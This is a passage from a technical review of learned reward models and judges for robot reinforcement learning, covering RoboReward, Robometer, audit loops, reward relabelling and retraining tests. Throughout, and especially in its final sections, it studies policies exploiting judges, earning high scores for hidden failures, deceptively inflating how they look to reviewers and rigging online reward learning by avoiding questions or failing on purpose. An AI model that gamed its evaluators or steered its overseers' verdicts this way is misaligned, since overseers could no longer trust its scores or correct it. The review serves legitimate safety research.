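where r is the network's reward. Suppose the curve for the cup robot stands at 0.3 when the gripper closes and at 0.6 when the cup is halfway across the table, and the network gives these frames 0.50 and 0.55. The loss is 0.05, and it falls to zero once the gap between the two rewards reaches 0.1. A second term pushes the reward above 0.9 for frames that the person marked as successful and below 0.7 for the rest.

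The network can then label stored experience that no one has sketched. The team had more than 400 hours of recordings, many made for other tasks, and could use them to train a policy for a new task without running the robot.

Early policies often exploited what the researchers call delusions, unwanted behaviours that the network rewards highly. People sketched new curves for some of those runs, and the researchers retrained the network and then the policy. Each task typically took two or three rounds. Sketching suits only tasks with steady progress toward a goal, so it would be hard to draw a curve for walking, which repeats the same movements.

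### Judges that work across tasks

Public robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a judge trained on them has few examples of failure to learn from. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failures from successful recordings. They changed a video's instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos off before the robot had finished. Language models wrote and filtered the labels for the 45,072 training examples, and people verified all 2,831 examples in the test set.

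The resulting judge, RoboReward, gives a complete run a score from 1 to 5. Its average error on the test set was 0.665 points, slightly lower than the 0.691 of GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model. Accuracy varied a lot between robots, and the error was 1.394 on videos of one two-armed robot.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that scores every frame, trained on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. For a successful demonstration of T frames, the progress label at frame t is t/T, so a demonstrator who hesitates still counts as making progress. Failed runs have no such labels, so the software builds comparisons instead. It ranks a success above a failure at the same task, a run that matches the instruction above one that doesn't, and a video played forward above the same video partly rewound.

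When the judge was trained on progress labels alone, its ordering of failed, mediocre and successful runs had a correlation of 0.31 with the correct order, where 1 is perfect agreement. Adding comparisons that included failed runs to the training raised this to 0.64. The two versions of RoboReward scored 0.47 and 0.50.

TOPReward skips reward training altogether. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, show an existing vision-language model the video so far, followed by a statement that the robot completes the task. The reward is

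$$r_t = \log p(\text{"True"} \mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

If the probability of "True" rises from 0.02 to 0.60 as the cup arrives, the reward rises from −3.9 to −0.5. The researchers built a benchmark of 130 tasks on four types of robot. They combined several such scores to detect success in 279 attempts from the benchmark. Given one success and one failure, the larger of two models ranked the success higher 96.5% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Robometer.

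Chen and colleagues used the scores only to weight the parts of each demonstration in imitation learning. This improved results on all six physical tasks tested, but a policy that copies recorded demonstrations has little opportunity to find behaviour that the judge overrates.

Reinforcement learning is a harder test. The table gives success rates on physical arms, each from 20 trials. Lee and colleagues used the larger RoboReward model for the first two tasks, and Liang and colleagues used the smaller one for the last two.

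| Task | Before training | Trained on human verdicts | Trained on RoboReward | Trained on Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a toy monkey onto a towel | 5% | 75% | 50% | Not tested |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 90% | 80% | Not tested |
| One-stage task | 20% | Not tested | 55% | 85% |
| Two-stage task | 20% | Not tested | 20% | 70% |

Learned judges can train robots, though RoboReward did worse than a person. Liang and colleagues found that it often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

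Lee and colleagues also found, in simulation, that more accurate judges produced more successful policies (a correlation of 0.83). This is good evidence for testing a judge on recorded runs before using it. But they measured the policies only by success rate, which doesn't show what a robot does when it fails.

### Cheaper verdicts and weaker evidence

In their survey *No Free Checker*, Wan and colleagues compare ways of judging robots by availability (how easily, early and often verdicts can be obtained) and credibility (how much a high score reveals about the task). Their main claim is that credibility falls as availability rises. They place human judges at the most credible end, followed by written rules, trained or pretrained models, and finally signals from the policy itself, such as its confidence in its next action. That confidence is easy to obtain, but a robot that has learned to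 tilt the cup may also be confident when it does so.

The claim that judges needing fewer resources are less credible is a judgment about the literature, since Wan and colleagues do not measure credibility on a common scale. Written rules fit this pattern poorly, because in a simulator that reports the exact position of every object, a rule needs few resources and is reliable about whatever it covers. TOPReward also detected success at least as well as Robometer, despite needing no reward training. The claim is more convincing when it is about the evidence for each judge, because researchers have done the least to validate the judges that need the fewest resources.

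How accurate a judge must be depends on what it is used for. Suppose engineers want to know which of two finished policies carries the cup better. The first is careful in 60% of runs and the second in 40%. In another 5% of each policy's runs, water falls behind the laptop's screen, where the camera can't see it, and the judge wrongly passes those runs. The judge therefore passes 65% of the first policy's runs and 45% of the second's. The ranking is still correct because neither policy has trained on the judge's scores and the errors affect both about equally.

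Training on the judge's scores reinforces whatever behavior earns a high score. Even if the judge overrates only one rare kind of run, the policy can learn to produce that kind more often.

### When the policy moves into the other 5%

Luo and colleagues use a standard formula to predict this shift. If training maximises the score but also penalises the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour, the best policy produces a run τ with probability

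$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

π₀ is the starting policy, r is the judge's score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller β allows stronger training.

Suppose the cup robot starts with 40% careful deliveries, 55% visible failures and 5% hidden spills. The judge scores these 0.8, 0.1 and 1.0 respectively, and any score above 0.5 is a pass. Hidden spills score highest because the robot hurries and the spill is out of view. The judge correctly passes or fails 95% of the starting policy's runs.

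| Strength of training (1/β) | Careful deliveries | Visible failures | Hidden spills | Judge's accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 55% | 5% | 95% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 66% | 22% | 12% | 88% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 72% | 3% | 25% | 75% | 0.83 |
| 20 | 13% | 0% | 87% | 13% | 0.97 |

The judge never changes, and the average score it gives rises throughout training. At first, careful deliveries and hidden spills both replace visible failures, so the true success rate and the number of soaked laptops both rise. With stronger training, hidden spills also replace careful deliveries.

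The formula only reweights behaviour that the starting policy already produces. Real training can also create new behaviour, which may expose errors that no test on the starting policy's runs would reveal.

### Scoring the policy with judges it never trained on

Wan and colleagues propose scoring policies with a panel of other judges, held out from training. Engineers score an early and a late version of the policy with both the training judge and the panel, then calculate

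$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{training judge}}}$$

where each Δ is the rise in average score. A ratio of 1 means that the panel confirms the whole gain, 0 means it confirms none, and a negative ratio means that the panel's scores fell.

Suppose a held-out judge scores the cup robot using video from a second camera and gives hidden spills 0.1. At a training strength of 5, its average score rises from 0.38 to 0.61 while the training judge's rises from 0.43 to 0.83, so the ratio of the held-out judge's gain to the training judge's is about 0.56. At a strength of 20, the held-out judge's average is only 0.19, and the ratio is about −0.35. Engineers could detect the problem by comparing the two judges' averages, without knowing the true success rate.

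This works only if the panel doesn't make the same mistakes as the training judge. That is hard to guarantee because RoboReward, Robometer and the best versions of TOPReward all build on Qwen3-VL, a family of vision-language models. A panel given the same camera footage would also miss the hidden spills.

In a survey whose literature search ended in early July 2026, Wan and colleagues reported largely undeveloped research on how far a robot policy can train against a learned judge before the scores stop tracking the task. They also reported that nobody had built a shared benchmark for how easily policies can exploit different judges. The evidence that a judge's agreement with people can differ from its usefulness in training came from language models. Wan and colleagues warned that a statistical error margin calculated before training may not hold afterwards, because the judge then scores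 different kinds of runs.

### What robots learned from flawed judges

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), which appeared shortly before the survey's search ended, gives an example of the problem. It describes a policy trained on a simulated nut-assembly task using only a vision-language model's scores. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never solved the task, because the model kept rewarding successes that hadn't happened.

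Anyone who tracked true success would notice that failure. In October 2026, Luo and colleagues reported a rise in wrong-drawer failures that is harder to notice, because success rose too. Their simulated experiments allow a closer comparison than the trials on a physical arm. The starting policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of runs and failed by opening a wrong one in 14.1%. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

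| What supplied the reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer had looked accurate on the starting policy's runs, scoring the success higher in 85% of pairs of one success and one failure. For pairs with a wrong-drawer failure, that fell to 54%, little better than chance. The overall figure hid this weakness because most failures made hardly any progress and were easy to recognise. RoboReward gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95, so using it as the panel would probably have endorsed much of what Robometer wrongly rewarded.

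Luo and colleagues turn the formula into a check that engineers can run before training. They run the starting policy 120 to 512 times, label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and compare the judge's average scores. On the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61 under Robometer and all runs averaged 0.32, so the formula predicts that training will make those failures more common. Software can label the runs in simulation. For a physical robot, a person can label them from video, which is far less work than labelling the 5,040 attempts in a training run.

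The check also worked on a second task, in which the robot had to stack one of two cubes. Before training, the researchers predicted that Robometer would encourage stacking the wrong cube in one of three arrangements. In that arrangement, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%, and in the other two they fell from 18% to zero. The check was right in all nine studies, and the researchers had made seven of the predictions before training.

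All nine studies used the same two tasks, though. The check also requires someone to define the suspicious kind of failure, and the starting policy must already produce that failure, so the check would miss an exploit that appears only later in training.

The researchers also found a fix for policies trained in simulation. After each run, software returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the images again and gives them to Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no credit. On the physical arm, policies trained this way opened a wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained with ordinary Robometer, and success rates were about the same. But the fix would also hide damage to other objects. If the robot knocked over a laptop while moving a cup, the software would set the laptop upright before rendering the images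 for Robometer.

*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) examines how learning changes the situations a success judge has to assess, and calls *CriticHack* the closest robotic comparison. There are therefore still few published measurements of this problem on robots.

### Auditing the scores of imagined runs

Engineers can also train a model to predict when the judge is wrong. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for imagined runs, which are videos that a world model generates to predict what would happen if the robot took certain actions. Either the world model or the judge can be wrong. For example, an imagined grasp may look secure when the real one would slip.

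The system chooses which recorded runs a policy should imitate. It has five short runs for each starting situation, including the existing training example. A reward model takes an imagined video of each run and predicts its progress, goal correctness, handling, safety and stability, as well as an overall score between 0 and 1. A small network, the auditor, then estimates the risk that the overall score is much too high.

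The auditor learns from simulated runs whose predicted and actual quality are both known. It learns to flag cases where the reward model predicted a score of at least 0.58, the actual score was at most 0.42, and the gap was at least 0.20. The highest-scoring run replaces the existing example only if its predicted score is more than 0.15 higher and its estimated risk is at most 0.50. The policy then imitates the recorded run rather than the imagined one.

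On 40 simulated tasks, policies trained on the audited selection succeeded 76.25% of the time. Policies trained on a selection made with the same 0.15 margin but no auditor succeeded 74.78% of the time, and those trained on the existing examples succeeded 73.25% of the time. The audited selection was still unreliable. In a separate test, 59 of its 111 accepted replacements were worse than the examples they replaced. When replacements were chosen by predicted score alone, 219 of 310 were worse.

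Kong and colleagues then recorded 300 runs on a physical arm, in 60 groups of five. The tasks were pushing a block over a line, placing exactly one cup on a platform and moving a specified cup. The reward model scored videos of these runs rather than imagined runs. The table shows how many of the 60 selected runs were good.

| Selection method | Completed the task | Completed it cleanly |
|---|---|---|
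| Highest predicted score | 45 (75%) | 35 (58.33%) |
| With the margin and auditor | 47 (78.33%) | 42 (70%) |

A clean run completed the task with a stable result and no collisions, wrong objects or unnecessary recovery movements. In one group, the highest-scoring run pushed the block over the line but hit an obstacle. Its predicted score was 0.83, compared with 0.62 for the existing example. The system kept the existing example, which had no collision, because the auditor rated the new run's risk at 0.72.

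Completion rose by only two runs, and the larger gain in clean runs is more relevant to safety. These figures describe the runs the system selected, and nobody trained a policy on those runs. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the auditor from the effect of the margin.

Most of this audit is automated. Software computes the quality labels from the simulator's records, and the reward model, the auditor and the selection rule need no human verdicts. The researchers set the weights and thresholds and judged the physical runs from video. Choosing the best of five recorded runs also tests a judge much less severely than making thousands of attempts to raise the score it gives. Kong and colleagues leave open how much new feedback from real runs the auditor would need when the models or the candidate runs change.

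## Does revising the reward disturb policy optimisation?

If reviewers find that a reward model overrates hidden spills, engineers can correct the model, but by then the policy has learned from the old scores. The reason to revise often is that a policy keeps reaching situations nobody has judged, as Christiano and colleagues found when they collected all the comparisons at the start. But a policy trained on a changing reward may become unstable or forget skills, so Bharadhwaj wanted long intervals between reward switches.

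### One step with two scores

Suppose an off-policy algorithm has stored 800 steps in which the cup robot tilts the cup, each with a reward of +1. After a review, the same step earns −1. The robot tilts the cup 200 more times, and the buffer now holds both kinds of label. Ignoring later rewards, the value estimate for tilting settles at the average:

$$\frac{800 \times 1 + 200 \times (-1)}{1000} = 0.6$$

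If keeping the cup level is worth 0.2, the policy continues to tilt it, even though tilting is now much worse. The robot would have to tilt the cup 534 times under the new reward before the estimated value of tilting fell below 0.2.

Q-learning also spreads the error backward. The action just before the tilt gets 0.59 from the discounted value of what follows, when it should get 0.20.

Relabelling means recalculating the reward of every stored step with the new reward function, so all 800 old steps then have a reward of −1. The value estimate still starts at its old level of 1, but with a learning rate of 0.1 it drops below 0.2 after five updates.

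### Collecting new experience or relabelling the old

Christiano and colleagues avoided mixed labels by using on-policy methods. A revision can still disturb these methods briefly, because the baseline (the estimate of what the robot usually collects) was learned under the old reward. If the baseline is 1 and the new reward gives −1 for tilting and 0.2 for a level carry, both look worse than usual. Over many attempts the update still favours the level carry, since subtracting the baseline lowers both by the same amount. But a small batch containing mostly level carries would push the policy away from them if the baseline had not yet adjusted to the new reward.

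The larger problem is the number of new attempts the robot must make. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead keeps the stored experience and relabels the whole buffer after every update to the reward model. It also adds a pretraining phase, before reviewers give any feedback, in which the robot explores for 10,000 steps and earns reward for reaching situations unlike those already in its buffer. This gives reviewers more varied clips to compare, and relabelling lets the policy learn from the exploration as well.

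The researchers tested relabelling and pretraining on a simulated four-legged robot, using 1,400 comparisons and averaging the results over ten runs. Relabelling alone improved performance significantly. Adding pretraining made learning faster and the final policy better.

On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons performed as well as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. An on-policy version of the 2017 method performed worse than its algorithm did with the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. This difference may not be due to relabelling alone, because the two methods also differed in pretraining and in how they chose clips. When Lee and colleagues gave the on-policy method the same pretraining, it improved on two of the robots.

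Relabelling has become routine. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) and *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) both describe relabelling the entire buffer after each reward update. But this works only if the buffer contains the data needed to compute the new reward. If engineers add a penalty for passing over the laptop but never recorded where the laptop was, they can't rescore Monday's attempts.

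### Making the reward change more gently

Another approach is to slow the change in the reward. Qian, Weng and Tan (2023), in *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a target reward network, which is a delayed copy of the reward model that the software refreshes at intervals. The policy trains on a weighted sum of the two:

$$r_{\text{train}} = w\, r_{\text{current}} + (1-w)\, r_{\text{delayed}}$$

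With equal weights, a tilt whose reward has changed from +1 to −1 scores 0 until the next refresh. The researchers also set the learning rates so that the value estimate learned at least as fast as the policy, and the reward at least as fast as the value estimate.

On a simulated driving task, removing the target network lowered performance and made it more variable. The policy was trained with PPO, an on-policy algorithm, so using fresh experience had not fully solved the problem. But the reward model was trained on an overall driving score rather than people's verdicts. The target network's delay is also a drawback in a safety audit, because the robot trains for a while on a reward that engineers know to be wrong.

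Engineers can instead make the reward model itself steadier. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called REED, which also trains the reward model to predict an encoded version of the situation that follows each action. This training uses every stored step, so the model's internal features depend less on the few clips that reviewers have compared.

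The researchers measured how much the predicted reward for each stored step varied from one update to the next. REED's predictions varied less than ordinary PEBBLE's when there were few comparisons, but the difference was small with 500 or more. The table shows the return with 50 comparisons, as a share of the return of a policy trained on the true reward.

| Simulated task | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with REED |
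|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 21% | 66% |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 38% | 65% |
| HalfCheetah, running | 35% | 63% |

This version of REED failed on robot-arm tasks, where consecutive situations look so alike that the network learned to encode them all the same way. A second version raised the figure for pressing a button from 37% to 49% with 2,500 comparisons, but made no difference with 10,000. Metcalf and colleagues say steadiness explains only part of the gains, because REED's rewards were also better in themselves.

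### When the reward model forgets the task

Relabelling a buffer with a bad reward model only spreads the model's errors. Revising a reward model by fine-tuning it on a small set of new verdicts can cause such errors. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025), in *FLoRA*, call this catastrophic reward forgetting. The reward model stops rewarding the original task, so a policy that optimises it well will stop doing the task too. Bharadhwaj was worried about a different kind of forgetting, in which the policy loses a skill.

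In one example, a simulated robot arm can already close a drawer, and 200 new comparisons favour closing it from the right. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reward model gives high reward only in a narrow region. The policy learns to avoid the left side but may push against the table instead of the drawer.

FLoRA freezes the original reward model and adds a small correction inside each layer. If W is a layer's original table of weights and x is its input, the layer now computes

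$$h = Wx + BAx$$

Training changes only B and A, which are long, narrow tables. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W has 65,536 weights, while B and A together have 8,192 at the setting the researchers used. B starts at zero, so the revised reward is initially identical to the old one. Cao and colleagues' residual reward also preserves the original, but it adds a complete second network, whereas FLoRA limits how complex the change can be.

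The method still involves a tradeoff. On the simulated drawer task with 200 comparisons, FLoRA's policy earned more of the original task reward than the fine-tuned one (3,576 against 2,971) but followed the new preference less well (−94 against −18, where higher is better). With 400 comparisons, it did better on both.

Marta and colleagues also tested the policies on physical robots. A four-legged Spot robot had to follow a person while staying on one side of them, and a Franka arm had to close a drawer slowly. SURF is a rival method that generates extra training data from the comparisons.

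| Result | FLoRA | SURF | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot: completed the original task | 65% | 75% | 10% |
| Spot: near-collisions | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Arm: distance it pushed the drawer | 2.58 cm | 1.40 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Arm: speed | 0.018 m/s | 0.029 m/s | 0.023 m/s |

Spot ran each method 20 times, so FLoRA's 13 successes and SURF's 15 are effectively a tie. Spot succeeded only twice after fine-tuning, which is a clear sign of forgetting. No method closed the real drawer completely, because its spring behaved differently from the simulated one. A program supplied the preferences for both robots, but the researchers saw no difference when they answered the questions themselves.

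If an audit loop stores every verdict, a simpler option is to train on the old and new comparisons together. On a simulated button-pressing task with 200 new comparisons, this kept as much task reward as FLoRA and satisfied the new preference better. With 400, FLoRA did better on both measures. FLoRA is therefore most useful when the old comparisons are no longer available, for example because another company trained the original reward model.

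### Which remedies suit a sudden switch

Reward switching, as Bharadhwaj proposed, is a harder test for policy optimisation than a small update to a neural network. The remedies differ in how much of the old reward they keep.

| Remedy | What happens to the old reward | Can it handle a sudden switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Learn only from fresh attempts | Training stops using it | Yes, but the robot needs new attempts |
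| Relabel the buffer | The new reward replaces it on every stored step | Yes, if the records contain what the new reward needs |
| Target reward network | Training blends it with the new reward for a time | Only by delaying the switch |
| REED | The reward model changes, but less erratically | No help if both rewards are handwritten |
| FLoRA | It stays in place under a small correction | Only if the task stays largely the same |

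Another option is to tell the policy which reward is in force. *Dual-Force* (2025), a method for learning varied behaviours from recorded data, computes a compact code for the current reward from a sample of situations and their rewards, and feeds it into both the policy and the value estimate. A revised reward then becomes another task in a family, and the network doesn't have to overwrite what it learned under the previous reward. In that work the algorithm changes the rewards, rather than reviewers, so the method's value in an audit loop is untested.

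### How often to revise

Revising the reward after every few verdicts can train the policy on noise. Suppose 70% of verdicts favour the careful carry over the hurried one. The majority of five verdicts still favours the hurried carry about 16% of the time, compared with about 2% for the majority of 25. If the reward model learns from all the verdicts so far, this risk is greatest early in training and shrinks as verdicts accumulate. But waiting too long between revisions gives the policy more time to find and exploit errors in the current reward.

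Published feedback schedules vary. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) lists a feedback session every 5,000 steps in a run of 500,000, with 20 questions per session and at most 2,000 in total. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* collects feedback often at first and then less often, so that the policy has longer to adapt to each new reward.

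There is little evidence for any particular schedule. In the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues compared schedules for the number of questions per session and found that a constant number worked better than one that changed according to a rule. That test used PEBBLE with an error-free simulated teacher, so it provides little evidence about noisy verdicts. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) reports no measurable benefit from updating the reward more than once per batch of labels. Its experiments also fixed the reward for a final phase of training, which gives the policy a stable objective before evaluation.

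Restarting the policy after each revision avoids the moving objective altogether but requires more training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* did this in every round, for its own method and for the alternatives. It also refitted each correction or learned reward from scratch on all the comparisons so far. The performance of some alternatives still rose and fell. Outdated labels can't explain this, because the policies learned from fresh attempts. The researchers attribute the swings to the rewards themselves, because a small change in a reward can make a very different behaviour optimal.

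### Rewards that fail to train a second policy

A policy can perform well after many revisions even if the final reward is flawed. For example, it may have learned to grasp a cup under one version of the reward and to carry it level under a later version that no longer encourages grasping. Engineers can test the final reward by freezing it and training a new policy from scratch.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, ran this test on the simulated HalfCheetah robot. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five new policies on each.

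More training between rounds gave the original policy a higher true return, but new policies trained on its reward did worse. The longer schedule would therefore have looked better to someone who checked only the original policy.

The researchers suspect the cause is which clips the reward model was trained on. With 8 million steps, the original policy was soon running well, so most comparisons were between good clips, whereas with 1 million the clips covered a wider range of performance. A new policy starts with random movements, and a reward model trained on few bad or middling clips gives it poor guidance on how to improve. For the cup robot, this would be like comparing only smooth deliveries and then using the resulting reward to train an arm that can't yet hold a cup.

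A second experiment showed a different cause. In a small world with two rooms, the robot earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original policy rarely went outside, so the reward model had little evidence about the outer room and sometimes gave high rewards there by mistake. New policies could settle on behaviour that was wrongly rewarded, and some earned almost no true reward. With the average of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging barely affected the original policy, so its performance did not reveal the fault. Longer training between rounds did not noticeably worsen the problem in this simpler setting, so the HalfCheetah result may not generalise.

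These failures matter if engineers want to reuse the reward with a different robot or a newer algorithm, or if someone treats it as a record of what the reviewers wanted. They don't matter to engineers who need only the trained policy and will use it in the same conditions.

### Retraining tests with better results

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* includes a similar test of Preference-Based Reward Repair, using new random seeds. On the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks, new policies trained on the repaired rewards reached near-optimal performance. Training for longer than during the repair did no harm on the traffic task and helped on the pandemic task. On the insulin task, much longer training eventually made the policy worse. The researchers advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.

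Two features of the method probably help. It trains a new policy in each round, so a reward that worked only for an experienced policy would perform badly before the repair was finished. The designer's formula also supplies a reward in situations that no comparison covers. But the researchers retrained policies only on their own method's rewards, so the test can't show that rewards learned from scratch would have done worse on these tasks. The results also come from three seeds, and the tasks differ from McKinney's.

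Metcalf and colleagues compared new policies trained on the final reward with ones that had learned while the reward was changing. On the two-legged walker, the new policies usually did slightly worse, which suggests that the reward fitted the original policy's experience too closely. On the four-legged robot, new policies trained on REED's reward did better than the original ones whenever there were more than 200 comparisons, so learning under a changing reward seems to have held the original policies back there. The harm could have come from the changes themselves or from the poor quality of the early rewards, and the experiment can't separate the two.

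### Simulated and physical evidence

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators and scripted verdicts, though Lee and colleagues gave the verdicts themselves in some of the PEBBLE experiments. With 200 of their answers, a simulated robot learned to walk on both legs, whereas the benchmark's own reward had given top scores to a robot that used only one. This is good evidence that a person can steer a policy while its reward changes, but it doesn't show how much the changes disturb optimisation.

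The physical trials of FLoRA tested policies after a single adaptation of the reward. Cabi and colleagues revised sketched rewards for physical robots, but retrained the policy after each revision instead of revising the reward while the policy was learning. There is no comparable evidence on how frequent revisions during training affect learning on a physical robot.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

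McKinney and colleagues ran nearly the experiment needed, but their longer schedule also gave the original policy more training in total. A cleaner version would give every run the same 1,000 verdicts and number of training steps, and vary only how often the reward is revised, for example after every 10, 100 or 500 verdicts. Each run would use relabelling so that outdated rewards in the buffer could not explain the differences.

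Researchers would then freeze each final reward and train new policies on it from scratch, for as many steps as the original policy. If the new policies did better than the original, changing the reward during training had held the original back. If the original did well and the new policies failed, the final reward worked only because of what the original had already learned. If both did badly, the final reward would be the most likely cause. Continuing to train the original policy on the frozen reward would show whether any harm was temporary.

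The experiment needs 90 training runs, with three schedules, five runs of each schedule and five new policies per reward. That is feasible in a simulator, where the results can be graded using the true reward. On a physical arm, the experiment would take about 180 hours if each run took about two hours, as HIL-SERL did per task, and people would have to judge the finished policies without knowing which schedule had produced them.

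## Does passing review show that a robot is reliable and safe?

Suppose the audit loop has run smoothly and the reviewers have passed the final policy. Someone must now decide whether the robot can carry water around an office full of laptops. The usefulness of the reviewers' verdicts depends first on whether they could see the robot's mistakes.

### What the camera hides

The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object came from the same project as Christiano and colleagues' comparison method, according to OpenAI's blog post announcing that work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Reviewers presumably preferred clips that looked like a grasp, so the reward model learned to reward that appearance, and the policy learned an easy way to produce it. This didn't require the policy to plan a deception.

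Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out when to expect this. They assume that a reviewer sees only part of each run, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers the run with the higher expected return. If the reward model ignores this and treats the reviewer as seeing everything, training maximises

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o(\tau))\, G(\tau')$$

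Here o(τ) is what the reviewer sees of run τ, and G is the true return. B is the probability the reviewer gives to each run τ′ that could explain what they saw. The robot is therefore trained to produce runs that look good to the reviewer.

Suppose a laptop's screen hides part of the table, and the reviewer gives probability p to a spill whenever the cup passes behind it.

| Way of carrying the cup | What the reviewer sees | True return | Reviewer's estimate |
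|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly, in full view | A dry delivery | 5 | 5 |
| Carefully, behind the screen | The cup disappears, then arrives | 8 | 8 − 18p |
| Hurriedly, behind the screen, with a spill | The cup disappears, then arrives | −10 | 8 − 18p |

If p is below 1/6, both hidden routes look better than the slow one, and the robot has no incentive to keep the cup level. If hurrying also makes the cup reappear sooner, the robot will probably learn to spill. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy looks better than the truly best policy because reviewers overestimate it more.

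If p is above 1/6, the robot takes the slow route, even though carrying the cup carefully behind the screen would be worth more. This is overjustification, in which the robot gives up real value to avoid being underrated. Lang and colleagues prove that, if any given situation always looks the same to the reviewer, a policy that looks best to the reviewer but does not have the highest true return must have at least one of these faults. In the cup example, making reviewers more suspicious only replaces the first fault with overjustification.

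Engineers can instead build the reviewer's beliefs into the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated reviewer on small software-installation tasks. This approach produced the best policy in three of four cases, while the standard method produced it in none. But it can't solve the cup problem unless reviewers see more, because their choices reveal only the average value of the two hidden routes.

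A camera behind the screen would distinguish the two routes. A force sensor in the robot's wrist could also help, because a cup that has lost water weighs less. Huang and colleagues expect that moving their simulated safety checks to physical robots will require force and contact sensing for collisions and grasps, and object tracking for spills. They warn that these measurements will be noisy. Engineers could also inspect the table after a random sample of runs, which fits Lang and colleagues' suggestion of combining a few full observations, which take more effort, with many partial ones that take less.

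*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes blind tests in which evaluators compare two robot policies without knowing which is which. Blinding prevents evaluators from favouring a policy they know, but they would still miss water behind a screen. A learned judge that receives the same video would miss it too, and the safety guarantee for learned costs would fail because it requires correct labels.

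### When a robot can gain by steering the verdicts

A different problem arises if training counts the reward a robot will receive after reviewers have changed the formula. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that maximises a reward function while still learning what that function is. The value of its policy π is

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R(h)$$

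where h is a complete run, R(h) is the return of that run under reward function R, and P(R | h) is the probability that R turns out to be the right reward function after that run. The agent can raise V by performing better. It can also act so that the process settles on a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy changes the reward function it can expect to end up with. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, so the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

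In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a reward function. The banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1.

| What the parents would say | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with either career equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
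| Independent answers, with either career equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the second row, the child can't favour banking on average, but when the parents disagree, the career still depends on which parent the child asks. In the third row, the child gets 10 by asking the mother and 1 by asking the father.

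Now suppose that asking the mother lowers the banker reward from 10 to 9 and the doctor reward from 1 to 0. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1, even though asking is worse under both rewards.

An agent may also gain by not asking humans what they want. Armstrong and colleagues used Q-learning to train a simulated robot in a small grid where both parents, if asked which career it should pursue, would say "doctor". Until the robot asked, its reward was an equal mixture of the banker and doctor rewards. It learned to go straight to the banker's money, for a nominal return of 4.9. Its return under the doctor reward, which was the correct one, was −0.1.

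The cup robot could similarly hide its spills so that reviewers don't add a spill penalty. If a failed segment would lead to an easier reward function, the robot could instead gain by failing on purpose.

Armstrong and colleagues write that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, and this would apply to most audit loops. But the robot has an incentive to exploit this only if training optimises its behaviour across changes in the reward, which most of the methods described earlier don't do. In Christiano and colleagues' method, each policy update maximises the current reward model's predictions and doesn't reward the policy for influencing later verdicts. ITERS and Preference-Based Reward Repair keep the reward fixed between reviews.

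Bharadhwaj's reward switching also avoids the incentive if every attempt ends before a switch and the software scores it under a single formula. The risk is greater if the robot learns from one continuous run that spans several switches. Even then, with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is weighted by only about 0.00004, so long intervals between switches limit the incentive to the last few hundred steps before each switch.

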